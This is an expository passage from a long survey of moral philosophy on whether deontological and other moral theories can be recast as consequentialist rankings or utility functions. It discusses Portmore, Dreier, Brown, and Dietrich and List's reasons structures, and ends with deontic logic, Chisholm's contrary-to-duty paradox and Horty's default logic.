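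Theories with two rankings still evaluate acts by their outcomes, but no single utility function on outcomes matches them. Suppose you could also give the stranger a glass of water, which would raise the value of giving by 0.1 in every column. If you can only take the aspirin or give it away, either is permissible, so the two options need equal scores. The same is true of taking the aspirin and giving it away with water. Giving it with water and giving it without must then score the same. But if those are your only options, giving it with water ranks higher on both rankings, so giving it without is impermissible. A single function can fit these verdicts only if an option's score may change with the alternatives.

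### A recipe for every theory

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a general method, which is to treat whatever a theory considers relevant to whether acts are right as relevant to how outcomes rank. The simplest version, which he calls the Footian procedure after the philosopher Philippa Foot, ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids. If the theory also holds that some permissible acts are morally better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the same order. For a Kantian who thinks that right acts are those that respect humanity, the outcomes of such acts rank highest.

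The Extensional Equivalence Thesis, as Dreier calls it, is the claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdict on every act. Because the thesis covers only plausible views, he can set aside theories like the strict promise rule, on which every option can be wrong.

A LessWrong post, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, gives a popular version of the claim, based on work by Martin Peterson. It adds what it calls an asymmetry argument for consequentialism. The argument is that consequentialists can account for rights, duties and virtues, but theories based on them cannot account for the importance of consequences, so it is better to be a consequentialist.

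Commenters on the post found several problems with this. One pointed out that every agent has a function that assigns 1 to what it wants to do and 0 to everything else, which makes the result "as true as it is irrelevant". Another noted that "always choose the action that maximises utility" is a rule, so one can translate consequentialism into a theory of duty. A theory of duty can also include promoting good consequences among its duties, so the supposed asymmetry doesn't exist. These objections don't refute the representation result, but the result gives no reason to become a consequentialist.

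Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that the recipe fails even for Kant's and Aristotle's theories. Derek Parfit imagined a gangster who pays for his coffee, but for bad reasons. On Hurley's reading, a Kantian gives two verdicts: the gangster does the right thing, but he doesn't act as duty requires, because he isn't moved by respect for the moral law. If the outcome being ranked is only that he pays, the ranking leaves out the second verdict. If the outcome is that he pays for the right reasons, the ranking matches both verdicts, but only by copying the whole of Kant's theory.

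Kant scholars disagree about whether the motive affects the verdict on the act, and a consequentializer can treat the motive as part of our assessment of the gangster's character. Hurley's complaint about copying matters only to someone who wants the result to be a distinct consequentialist theory, because a copy is enough to show that some function matches the verdicts.

### Why rewrite a theory at all?

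Portmore finds the structure of utilitarianism attractive, usually put as the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. But he thinks the theory has terrible implications, such as that you may kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. He hopes to keep the idea and avoid these implications by changing how outcomes are ranked.

Someone with this aim shouldn't use the Footian procedure, because it will reproduce a theory's mistakes. Portmore instead adjusts judgements about acts and judgements about preferences until they fit together. Suppose that, according to a theory, I ought to turn my daughter in to the police, but it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. One of these judgements has to change, and it may be the one about what I ought to do.

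Critics doubt that the idea that makes consequentialism attractive survives the rewriting. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) argues that consequentialism is compelling because of an outcome-based view of action on which killing and letting die are not importantly different. Ranking killing as worse than letting die restores the difference and undermines that appeal. Benjamin Sachs argues that if the attractive idea is only that you may always bring about the outcome you have most reason to want, non-consequentialists can accept it too, by adopting the ranking that the consequentializer has built for them.

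Rewriting a theory this way can also lose something that made it attractive. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder uses the example of Frances Kamm, who bases the wrongness of killing on people's inviolability, a status that makes it impermissible to violate them. Our acts can't change whether people have this status. A ranking can count violations as bad, but this is different from valuing inviolability. Schroeder thinks that a non-consequentialist who finds such an explanation more compelling than the idea of bringing about the best outcome has no reason to convert to consequentialism. Paul Hurley takes it as a fixed point that consequentialism is unacceptable and sets out to explain away its appeal, according to a *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026).

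Dreier and Louise instead use the rewriting to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. Schroeder points out that this is incompatible with Portmore's project. If the rewritten theory is the same theory in another notation, it can't be an improvement on the original.

A third group consequentializes moral theories only to make use of formal tools. Seth Lazar consequentializes his theory of duties to apply decision theory to cases where the facts are uncertain, and Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele model duties and virtues for similar reasons. They admit that their models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the justifications that people with these theories would give.

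Another limit, which the concert example points to, is that two sets of scores can agree whenever the facts are certain and still disagree about a gamble. Matching a theory's verdicts under certainty therefore doesn't settle what the theory implies when you're unsure whether you made a promise. That also depends on how strong the duty is, which the theory may not specify.

Some Kantians would refuse to calculate expected scores. If morality evaluates the principle on which you act, then acting on a given principle either satisfies your duty or doesn't, so there is no probability of satisfying it by which to multiply a score. Schroeder worries that putting such views in a consequentialist format makes them look more awkward than they are.

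He also argues that the format can distort practical decisions. Health economists often rank programmes by the total years of healthy life they save, and add other values only when there is a strong case for them. In 1996 Christopher Murray reviewed much evidence that people also care how health is distributed, but he left distribution out because the evidence conflicted, so the simplest function became the default. A single ranking can also hide moral differences. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say that this is wrong but has a better result than the permissible alternatives. A function that ranks wrong acts below permissible ones has to put the vaccination beside acts that are wrong in a quite different way, such as giving slightly too little to charity.

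The method may be worth using despite these drawbacks, and Schroeder finds Lazar's limited use of it promising. But someone who uses a consequentialist model because it is convenient hasn't thereby accepted consequentialism.

### Do equal verdicts make equal theories?

Dreier's argument that the distinction is empty rests on the Extensional Equivalence Thesis and the premise that theories whose verdicts are necessarily the same differ only in notation. If both are true, every plausible moral theory is already a form of consequentialism.

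Dreier supports the premise about notation with an example based on John Rawls. One person thinks an equal outcome isn't better, but that equality helps to make an act right. Another thinks equality makes outcomes better, and so helps to make acts right. They seem to disagree only about the word "good", because equality helps to make acts right in both theories. Dreier suspects this is true in general, given his view that we have no separate idea of a good outcome.

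Schroeder thinks that many deontologists do have such an idea. He cites a theory Robert Nozick sketched, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may never sacrifice a human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one being's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the ban on sacrifice only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible. It is then natural to say that happiness makes outcomes good and that the ban limits how we may pursue good outcomes. On this view, goodness is only part of what makes an act worth choosing. This seems to answer Dreier, who calls his own claim a hunch.

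He also faces a problem from an example by Frank Jackson. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, dreadful things if I raise only my left, and nothing very good or bad if I raise neither. I could raise both, but if I raise my left arm, I won't raise my right. Some theorists say that I shouldn't raise my left arm, because dreadful things will happen if I do. Others say that I should, because it is part of raising both, which is the best thing I can do. They agree about how the outcomes rank but disagree about what I ought to do, so "ranks highest" and "ought to be done" don't seem to mean the same thing.

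An older objection is that the consequentialist counterpart of a theory reverses the order of explanation. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. In the consequentialist counterpart, breaking the promise is wrong because its outcome ranks lower. This looks especially artificial under the Footian procedure, since we had to know which acts were wrong before we could rank any outcomes. Hurley says that such a ranking can be an "explanatory fifth wheel", which we could remove without the theory explaining any less.

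Portmore replies that it is Ross who has the order backwards. When we act, we try to make the world go a certain way, so our reasons for acting come from our reasons for wanting it to go that way. He also argues that we can judge what to prefer without first judging what is right. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and my child is in the smaller group. Perhaps he ought to save the larger group, but I ought to prefer that he save the smaller one.

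That example shows that preferences can have grounds of their own, but Sergio is the one acting in it and I only watch. Abe's case is harder because the preference and the verdict concern the same act. Portmore argues that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should blame himself more for breaking one than for letting two other people break theirs. Ross could answer that Abe should blame himself because breaking the promise was wrong, in which case the preference would still depend on the wrongness.

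Christopher Howard raises a related objection. Suppose the mafia will kill five people unless you kill a sixth. If killing is wrong because you should prefer not to be a killer, the explanation seems to be about your own moral record, not about the victim. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore replies with a view he calls Kantsequentialism. On this view, the victim is owed respect as a person, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill him, and that is why killing him is wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, because the explanation begins with the victim. But it doesn't show that the explanation has to mention what you ought to prefer, since a Kantian can say that killing him is wrong because he is owed respect.

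Even if Portmore is right about the order of explanation, that doesn't help Dreier. Portmore and the Kantian, like the Benthamite and the believer, can agree about which acts are wrong and still disagree about why.

The premise about notation, that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory, also implies that Bentham was a Kantian, which a consequentialist would not want to accept. Suppose we say that an act is right because it respects humanity, and that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. This theory "Kantianizes" Bentham, because it gives all of his verdicts and a Kantian explanation for them. The same method works for any two theories, as long as the features they treat as making acts right could coincide.

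Dreier accepts that the translation works in both directions. He prefers the consequentialist form because it makes some differences between theories easier to see, such as whether a theory gives everyone the same ranking or each agent a separate one.

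## Moral verdicts that no ranking of options reproduces

Dreier can treat a theory and its consequentialist counterpart as the same view in different notation only if the counterpart exists. That depends on whether a ranking of options can reproduce the theory's verdicts across different choice situations. To check this, we need to write down the verdicts without assuming a ranking.

Dietrich and List use a rightness function. For each choice situation K, it gives the set R(K) of available options that the theory permits. This set may contain all of the options, some or none. Besides a list of options, a choice situation can include who is choosing, what they have promised and the local customs.

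A ranking represents a rightness function if, in every choice situation, the permissible options are exactly those that rank at least as high as every available option. If we write x ≿ y for "x ranks at least as high as y", then

R(K) = {x available in K : x ≿ y for every y available in K}.

When at least one option in a situation is permissible, we can easily find a ranking that matches the moral verdicts by tying all the permissible options for first place. But the same ranking has to match the verdicts in every situation, which is harder to achieve.

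### The biggest slice of cake

In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest at a dinner party is too polite to take the biggest slice of cake. If the host offers a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium one or the small one. If someone else takes the big slice first, the medium slice becomes the biggest, and the guest may take only the small one.

Suppose a ranking represented these verdicts. The medium slice is permissible when all three are on the plate, so it ranks at least as high as each of them, including the small slice and itself. It should then also be permissible when only the medium and small slices are left, but politeness forbids taking it in that case. So no ranking of the slices represents these verdicts, even if it is incomplete or intransitive, and no utility function does either.

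The same problem arises for a relief worker in a famine who may keep any ration for herself except the largest, so it is not only a matter of manners.

In an appendix, Dietrich and List adapt a theorem that Marcel Richter published in 1971 to state that some ranking represents a rightness function if and only if the function satisfies the following condition. Suppose an option x is available in a situation K, and for each option y in K there is some situation, not necessarily the same one for each y, in which x is permissible while y is available. Then x must be permissible in K.

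If a ranking represents the function, then x ≿ y whenever x is permissible in some situation where y is available. If this holds for every y in K, x ranks at least as high as everything in K and is therefore permissible there, as the condition requires. Conversely, if the function satisfies the condition, we can define x ≿ y to mean that x is permissible in some situation where y is available. Every permissible option in K then ranks at least as high as everything in K, and the condition guarantees that no other option in K does.

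The cake example violates the condition. The medium slice is permissible when the small one is also available, so the condition requires it to be permissible when only those two are left, but it isn't permissible then.

### Doing enough good

Some philosophers think we needn't do the most good we can, as long as we do enough. This view is called satisficing. Suppose you can work for one of three charities, where you would do 100, 85 or 70 units of good, and an option is permissible if it does at least 80 per cent as much good as the best one available.

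| Available | Permissible |
|---|---|
| 100, 85, 70 | 100, 85 |
| 100, 85 | 100, 85 |
| 100, 70 | 100 |
| 85, 70 | 85, 70 |

A ranking does represent these verdicts if it places x at least as high as y (x ≿ y) exactly when x does at least 80 per cent as much good as y. An option then ranks at least as high as every alternative exactly when it does at least 80 per cent as much good as the best one. But this ranking isn't transitive. The 70 option ranks at least as high as the 85 option, because 80 per cent of 85 is 68, and the 85 option ranks at least as high as the 100 option, but the 70 option doesn't, because 80 per cent of 100 is 80.

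No ranking of the options reproduces these verdicts. If one did, 100 and 85 would rank equally, because both are permissible when they are the only options, and 85 and 70 would rank equally for the same reason. Then 100 and 70 would also rank equally, but only 100 is permissible when those are the only options.

We can keep transitivity if we give up completeness. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) describes a ranking that puts one option above another only if the second does less than 80 per cent as much good as the first, and otherwise treats different options as incomparable. An option is permissible if nothing available ranks above it. This gives the right verdicts, but 100 units of good and 85 units of the same good are obviously comparable. Someone who accepts the 80 per cent rule thinks that 100 is better and that you may choose 85 anyway.

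### Situations in which every option is wrong

If you have promised your Saturday to two friends, the strict promise rule forbids every option, so R(K) is empty. Philosophers call this a moral dilemma. An ordering of finitely many options always has at least one top option, so no ordering represents this verdict.

Dietrich and List consider the verdict that murder is wrong even when it is the only option. By the definition above, an option is permissible if it ranks at least as high as every available option, including itself. A ranking can therefore represent this verdict, but only if murder does not rank at least as high as itself. Such a ranking isn't an ordering, and since everything is at least as good as itself, we can no longer take a higher rank to mean a better option.

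### Brown's theorem

Brown asks which moral theories amount to the claim that one ought to maximise the good. He lets the consequentialist define "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. He argues that the claim could still be false, even though this definition seems to make it a tautology, by comparing it to the claim that burning releases phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for whatever substance all burning releases, and their theory was false because there is no such substance. Similarly, consequentialism is false if nothing fits the definition of the good.

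In Brown's model, an agent chooses from a finite set of possible worlds, one for each available act. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that the permissible choices are always the top-ranked ones. He proves that this holds if and only if the theory satisfies three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** any two agents who face the same options have the same permissible options.
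- **No moral dilemmas:** something is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y isn't in some situation where both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, let y ≿ x mean that y is permissible when the choice is just between x and y. Since something is always permissible, this ranking is complete. Suppose it weren't transitive, so that z ≿ y and y ≿ x but not z ≿ x.

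1. Between x and z, only x is permissible. By dominance, z is impermissible when all three are available.
2. If y were permissible among the three, dominance would make z impermissible in a choice between y and z. But z ≿ y, so y is impermissible among the three.
3. If x were permissible among the three, dominance would make y impermissible in a choice between x and y. But y ≿ x, so x is impermissible too.
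4. So nothing is permissible among the three, which contradicts the second condition.

A similar argument shows that the permissible options in larger sets are always the top-ranked ones, and agent neutrality extends the ranking to everyone.

Satisficing violates dominance. When all three charities are available, 85 is permissible and 70 isn't, but 70 becomes permissible when 85 is the only alternative. Brown gives another example, which he calls Paretian utilitarianism. Someone who thinks it is meaningless to compare one person's welfare with another's might say that an option is wrong only if some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Suppose three options give Ann and Ben welfare levels of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). With all three available, (1, 0) is wrong because (2, 0) is better for Ann and no worse for Ben, while (0, 1) is permissible. Without (2, 0),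 both remaining options are permissible.

An absolute theory of rights violates the second condition if rights can conflict. A rule that each person must keep their own promises violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world Abe breaks a promise and Bert keeps his, and in another Bert breaks his and Abe keeps his. Under this rule, Abe should choose the second world if he has to choose between them, but Bert should choose the first if he faces the same choice. Brown admits it is unrealistic to assume that different people can face the same options. If no two people could choose between the same worlds, agent neutrality would rule nothing out.

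Consequentializers usually respond to Abe's case by letting the ranking depend on the agent. Brown represents this as a ranking of world-person pairs. He objects that there is never exactly one such ranking, because Abe's and Bert's verdicts don't determine how a world for Abe compares with a world for Bert. This seems harmless, since neither of them has to make that comparison. Brown's proof also works for one agent at a time, so dominance and the absence of dilemmas are enough to give each person their own ordering. Brown would reply that there are then many things that ought to be maximised, one for each person, and so no such thing as the good. That matters if we want consequentialism to set everyone a common goal, but not if we only want a utility function for each agent.

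Brown isn't troubled that his theorem excludes some theories. He finds moral dilemmas implausible, and he thinks ruling them out counts in favour of consequentialism, because a doctrine compatible with every moral view would be empty.

### Cycles and impossible options

Martin Peterson's *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (2010) sets out to show that one can consequentialize every moral theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he handles a dilemma in which a theory forbids all three options, A, B and C, by ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each option then has another ranked above it, so each is wrong.

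Brown denies that a consequentialist may use an intransitive ranking. Whether or not Brown is right, no utility function can represent a cyclic ranking, because it isn't transitive.

A cycle also needs at least three options, so it cannot represent a dilemma between two. The two promises for one Saturday do leave a third option, staying in bed. But a cycle would have to rank staying in bed above helping one of your friends, even though staying in bed breaks both promises and helping breaks only one.

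A cycle can also make every option permissible. Dietrich and List describe a theory on which only x is permissible between x and y, only y between y and z, and only z between z and x, but all three are permissible when all are available. The ranking is a cycle, with x above y, y above z, and z above x. It gives the right verdicts if each option is scored by how many available options it ranks at least as high as, including itself, and the options with the highest score are permissible. When all three are available, each scores two. So whether a cycle permits everything or nothing depends on the rule that connects the ranking to the verdicts.

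*Why Impossible Options Are Better* (Talbot 2020) handles dilemmas by counting impossible actions as options. If you have made two promises and can keep only one, keeping both could score 2, keeping one 1 and keeping neither 0. Nothing you can do has the top score, so everything you can do is wrong. This restores a utility function, but we need some limit on which impossible actions count. Otherwise, even if you had made only one promise, to help a friend, helping them would be wrong because curing every disease this afternoon would score higher.

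### Options that occur only once

A more general way to find a utility function is to redescribe the options, and Dietrich and List show how to do this for any rightness function. They replace each option x with the pair (x, K), where K is the situation in which x is available. "The medium slice, when the big one is on the plate" and "the medium slice, when the big one has gone" are then different options. Each new option scores 1 if it is permissible in its situation and 0 if it isn't. Since no new option occurs in more than one situation, the scores can't conflict.

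This gives a utility function to every theory that always permits something, though it still can't represent a dilemma among finitely many options.

The method would work just as well for an arbitrary theory, such as one that permits the biggest slice only on Tuesdays, because it copies the verdicts one at a time. For the same reason, it explains none of them. The medium slice scores 0 once the big one has gone only because it is impermissible then. The scores don't help you choose at the next dinner party either, because that situation contains only new options.

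For a more informative redescription, we could divide the guest's options into "taking the biggest slice on offer" and "taking a slice that isn't the biggest", and score them 0 and 1. This captures why the forbidden choice is rude, and it also applies to new cakes. But to write the function this way, we first had to decide that being the biggest matters and the day of the week doesn't.

### Reasons structures

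Dietrich and List's alternative makes that decision an explicit part of the model. They leave the options as they are and describe them by their properties. Some properties depend only on the option. A vegetarian meal, for example, is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu. Others depend only on the situation, such as whether the menu offers two or more meals. Relational properties depend on both, since the same meal can have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

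A reasons structure has two parts:

- A normative relevance function N gives, for each situation K, the set N(K) of properties that matter there. If two situations have the same properties, the same things must matter in both.
- A weighing relation ⊵ compares sets of properties, where S ⊵ T means that S outweighs or ties with T. It doesn't have to be complete or transitive.

Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K. The reasons structure then entails these verdicts:

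R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K}.

In the cake example, we can let the only relevant property be "biggest on offer". The empty set ties with itself and outweighs the set containing this property. When all three slices are available, the big one has the property and the other two have no relevant properties, so either of the smaller slices is permissible. Once the big slice is gone, the medium one has the property and only the small one is permissible. If only one slice is left, a guest may take it only if the set containing "biggest on offer" ties with itself, which the theory has to specify.

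For utilitarianism, the relevant properties all have the form "the total welfare is w", and a property set with a higher w outweighs one with a lower w. If one option produces a total welfare of 15 and another produces 10, then {"the total welfare is 15"} outweighs {"the total welfare is 10"}, so only the first option is permissible.

For a theory of rights, the relevant properties are violations, such as "violates Ann's right" and "violates Ben's right". Suppose one option violates only Ann's right, another only Ben's, and the third both. Robert Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which we should minimise violations. On this theory a smaller set of violations outweighs a larger one, so either option with a single violation is permissible.

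A strict theory of rights has the same relevant properties but a different weighing relation. The empty set outweighs every other set and ties with itself. A set that contains any violation doesn't outweigh or tie with any set, including itself, so none of the three options is permissible. If we add an option that violates nobody's rights, that option is the only permissible one.

A reasons structure can also represent constraints on what an agent personally does. In Bernard Williams's example, a captain is about to kill twenty innocent people but will spare nineteen of them if Jim kills one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim must accept. Suppose instead that the property "the person choosing kills someone" is also relevant, that any set of properties that includes it ranks below any set that doesn't, and that no set that includes it outweighs or ties with any set. Jim must then refuse,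 because accepting has this property when he is the one choosing. Killing the twenty has it when the captain chooses, so he may not do that. The outcomes don't have to be described differently for Jim and the captain.

Verdicts that go round in a circle don't always need an intransitive weighing relation. Dietrich and List adapt an example inspired by Larry Temkin, with three options:

| Option | Total welfare |
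|---|---|
| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Suppose you can cure one person who would otherwise die, help 10,000 people, or spare billions a very slight impairment. Suppose also that you ought to help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, because this produces more welfare. But you ought to cure the one rather than help the billions, because letting someone die to spare others a very slight impairment would be disrespectful. These three verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the options reproduces them all.

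Suppose the relevant properties are total welfare and disrespect. An option that isn't disrespectful outweighs one that is, and if both or neither are disrespectful, the one with more welfare outweighs the other. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when curing the one person is also an option. These assumptions give all three verdicts with a transitive weighing relation. If all three options are available, you ought to help the 10,000, because helping the billions is then disrespectful and helping the 10,000 produces more welfare than curing the one person.

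### Same verdicts, different reasons

A rightness function doesn't determine a reasons structure, just as a utility function doesn't settle whether Bentham or the believer has the right explanation. According to ethical egoism, for example, each person should promote their own welfare. We can say that Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's when Ben does, or we can say that the same thing always matters, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing. The verdicts are the same, but the relevant properties vary from person to person in the first account, while in the second they are constant and relational.

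Dietrich and List prove that for any moral theory on which different things matter in different situations, there is another theory that gives the same verdicts and on which the same things matter in every situation. The second theory may have to count relational properties among the things that matter. So we can't tell from someone's verdicts alone whether they think that what matters morally varies between situations.

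Satisficing also has more than one reasons structure. Dietrich and List use the single relational property "at least 0.8 times as good as every alternative", and they claim that the theory can't be represented without relational or situational properties. But the 80 per cent ranking represents it without them, at least when all the totals are positive. The relevant properties are then the options' welfare totals, and {"the total is w"} outweighs or ties with {"the total is v"} whenever w is at least 0.8v. This weighing relation isn't transitive, but Dietrich and List's definition doesn't require it to be.

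Dietrich and List compare moral theories that reach the same verdicts to W. V. Quine's thesis that different scientific theories can fit the same observations. Some philosophers of science think that a theory only has to fit the observations, so the choice between theories that fit equally well doesn't matter much. Dreier takes a similar view of moral theories with the same verdicts. Scientific realists think that at most one of the competing explanations is true, and Dietrich and List think that anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should say the same about moral theories. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism reach the same verdicts, which he described as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Even if he was right, the theories could still disagree about what makes acts wrong.

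### Do reasons structures avoid triviality?

Dietrich and List show that, without restrictions on which properties can matter, reasons structures are as easy to construct as utility functions on redescribed options. If "being option x in situation K" can be a relevant property, we can let {"being option x in situation K"} outweigh or tie with {"being option y in situation K"} whenever x is permissible in K and y is available. Every rightness function then has a reasons structure, including the one about Tuesdays and dogs.

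Dietrich and List answer that we have to decide which properties could matter before we ask whether a theory has a reasons structure. The answer can then be no. If only a slice's own properties can matter, such as its weight, no reasons structure gives the verdicts in the cake example. They also prove a version of Richter's theorem that gives the exact condition for a reasons structure to exist for a given set of admissible properties.

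A consequentializer can do the same by allowing only redescriptions that mention properties that could matter, which makes the two approaches similar. If a weighing relation is complete and transitive and there are finitely many sets of relevant properties, we can number the sets so that the permissible options are those whose sets have the highest number. In the cake example, the empty set gets 1 and {"biggest on offer"} gets 0. This is a utility function on sets of relevant properties instead of on slices. Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible moral theories need an intransitive weighing relation, so such functions may exist for most theories that always permit something.

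The reasons structure adds a statement of which properties the numbers depend on, such as being the biggest slice on offer. But the framework leaves open which properties should be on the list. Dietrich and List suggest restricting it to properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. That would exclude "being option x in situation K", but not skin colour, which is simple and salient. A theory that gives some people fewer rights because of their skin colour can therefore have a tidy reasons structure. To reject that theory, we have to argue that skin colour doesn't matter morally.

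## Logics of obligation and formal models of rights

Dietrich and List's weighing relation still compares options through their properties. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, studies what follows from statements about what ought to be the case. Economists and philosophers who model rights begin with what each person has the power to decide. Neither tradition starts from amounts of value, but rankings appear in both.

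### Standard deontic logic

In deontic logic, Op means "it ought to be that p", where p can be any statement, such as "you help your friend on Saturday". "It is permissible that p" means that it isn't obligatory that not p, or ¬O¬p. Standard deontic logic adds three principles to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not":

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that q is true whenever p is, and p ought to be true, then q ought to be true.
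- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if logic alone proves p, then Op.

These principles assume that some possible worlds are ideal, and that Op is true when p is true in every ideal world. K holds because if "p → q" and p are both true in every ideal world, so is q. D holds because there is always at least one ideal world, and p can't be both true and false in it. Necessitation holds because logical truths are true in every world. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* notes that it is hard to see how a logical truth could be obligatory. It suggests reading Op as "the norms in force entail p", which makes Necessitation harmless because any set of norms entails every logical truth.

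This is close to the utility function for the promise rule. If we score ideal worlds 1 and all others 0, something is obligatory exactly when it is true in all the top-scoring worlds. Like that function, this logic does not allow dilemmas. Suppose you have promised your Saturday to both Ann and Ben, and take it as given that if you help Ann, you don't help Ben. Since you ought to help Ann, K implies that you ought not to help Ben, and D implies that it is false that you ought to help him.

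### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a simpler situation that this logic can't handle:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four statements could be true, and none seems to follow from the others. Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells them". The statements become Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. By K, statements 1 and 2 imply Ot. Statements 3 and 4 imply O¬t. By D, Ot and O¬t can't both be true, so the four statements are inconsistent.

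We could write statement 2 as g → Ot, to match statement 3. But it then follows from statement 4, because in ordinary logic any "if" statement is true when its condition is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down" would also follow. We could instead write statement 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), to match statement 2. It then follows from statement 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" has a false condition and is true in all of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reports that in many related systems the statements are also either inconsistent or not independent.

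Statement 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has failed to do what they ought. Duties to apologise or pay compensation are of this kind, so a logic of obligation has to account for them. Standard deontic logic can't represent them because it divides worlds only into ideal and not ideal. Jones goes in every ideal world, so the ideal worlds don't determine what he should do if he stays at home.

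### Ranking the worlds that aren't ideal

According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), Bengt Hansson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis concluded that contrary-to-duty obligations require an ordering of worlds. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) describes the resulting logic, which ranks worlds as best, second best and so on. The formula O(q/p), "q is obligatory given p", is true when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true.

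Chisholm's statements are now Og, O(t/g), O(¬t/¬g) and ¬g, and many rankings make all four true together. Here are two, with higher numbers for better worlds:

| World | One ranking | Another ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Jones goes and tells them | 3 | 3 |
| Jones goes without telling them | 2 | 0 |
| Jones stays at home and doesn't tell them | 1 | 2 |
| Jones stays at home and tells them | 0 | 1 |

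In both, the best world is one where he goes, the best world where he goes is one where he tells them, and the best world where he stays at home is one where he doesn't. They differ on whether turning up unannounced is better than staying at home, which Chisholm's statements leave open. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the logic can use an ordering of worlds without numbers. But a utility function can always represent an ordering of finitely many worlds, so this repair brings one back. That function must distinguish between more worlds than the promise rule's function, which scores every world with a broken promise 0 and so can't rank the ones where you apologise higher.

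"He ought not to tell them" no longer follows from "given that Jones stays at home, he ought not to tell them" and "Jones stays at home". Unconditionally, he still ought to go and to tell them. This seems right while he can still set off. Once it is too late, we should consider only the worlds where he stays at home, and in the best of those he doesn't tell them. The ranking doesn't determine when to restrict the worlds in this way, so we need an account of which facts are settled. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists many repairs, including some that let obligations change over time. It objects that people handle these cases easily, so a logic should handle them simply, and proposes treating each obligation as a constraint on worlds.

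There may also be no best world. Suppose Jones can arrive at any moment after noon, and earlier is always better. Whatever time he arrives, he could have arrived sooner. "All the best worlds are ones where q is true" is then trivially true for every q, so everything is obligatory. Lewis's version avoids this by making q obligatory given p if some world with p and q is better than every world with p but not q. Jones then ought to arrive before one o'clock, before half past twelve, and before any other time after noon, although he can't meet all these obligations at once.

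Logicians can also use rankings that no utility function represents. Parent and Benzmüller consider several conditions weaker than transitivity. One of them, the interval order condition, allows equal goodness to be intransitive, as it is under the 80 per cent rule for choosing a charity. A logic of conditional obligation can therefore express that rule. The rule permits you to pass over the charity that does 100 units of good, and if you do, the one that does 70 becomes permissible. The strongest system they discuss rules this out, because in that system using a permission never changes your other obligations. The system for interval orders lacks that principle.

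### Rules with exceptions

Ranking worlds works less well for rules that have exceptions. In John Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. So you don't eat with your fingers in the best worlds overall, but you do in the best worlds with asparagus. If one of the best worlds overall contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best worlds with asparagus, and you would both use your fingers and not use them. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, which implies that you ought not to be served any. But asparagus is just an exception to the rule, and there is nothing wrong with being served it.

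*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) models how a specific rule can override a general one without abolishing it. Parent ranks worlds by which norms on a list people violate in them. Following a specific rule doesn't count as violating the general rule it overrides. If asparagus is an exception to the rule against eating with your fingers, a dinner where you eat asparagus with your fingers is therefore as good as one with no asparagus where you don't use your fingers. This ranking alone would abolish the general rule, since people eat with their fingers in some of the best worlds. Parent keeps the rule by adding a separate ranking of how normal worlds are, so that an asparagus dinner can be unusual without being wrong.

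Parent also shows that one can translate the part of this system that deals with obligation into a logic that works directly from an explicit list of norms. The ranking remains but depends on the norms. This is the order of explanation that Carritt and Ross defended, in which wrongness comes before badness.

### Reasons with priorities

Horty's own theory doesn't rank worlds. Horty (2012) uses default logic, which Raymond Reiter developed for rules that hold unless something interferes. A reason becomes a default rule of the form "if X, then Y", and some rules have priority over others. To find out what you should do, you look for a set containing exactly the rules that meet three conditions:

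- **Triggered:** the facts, or the conclusions of other rules in the set, establish the rule's "if" part.
- **Not conflicted:** the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set don't rule out its conclusion.
- **Not defeated:** no triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that rules out its own.

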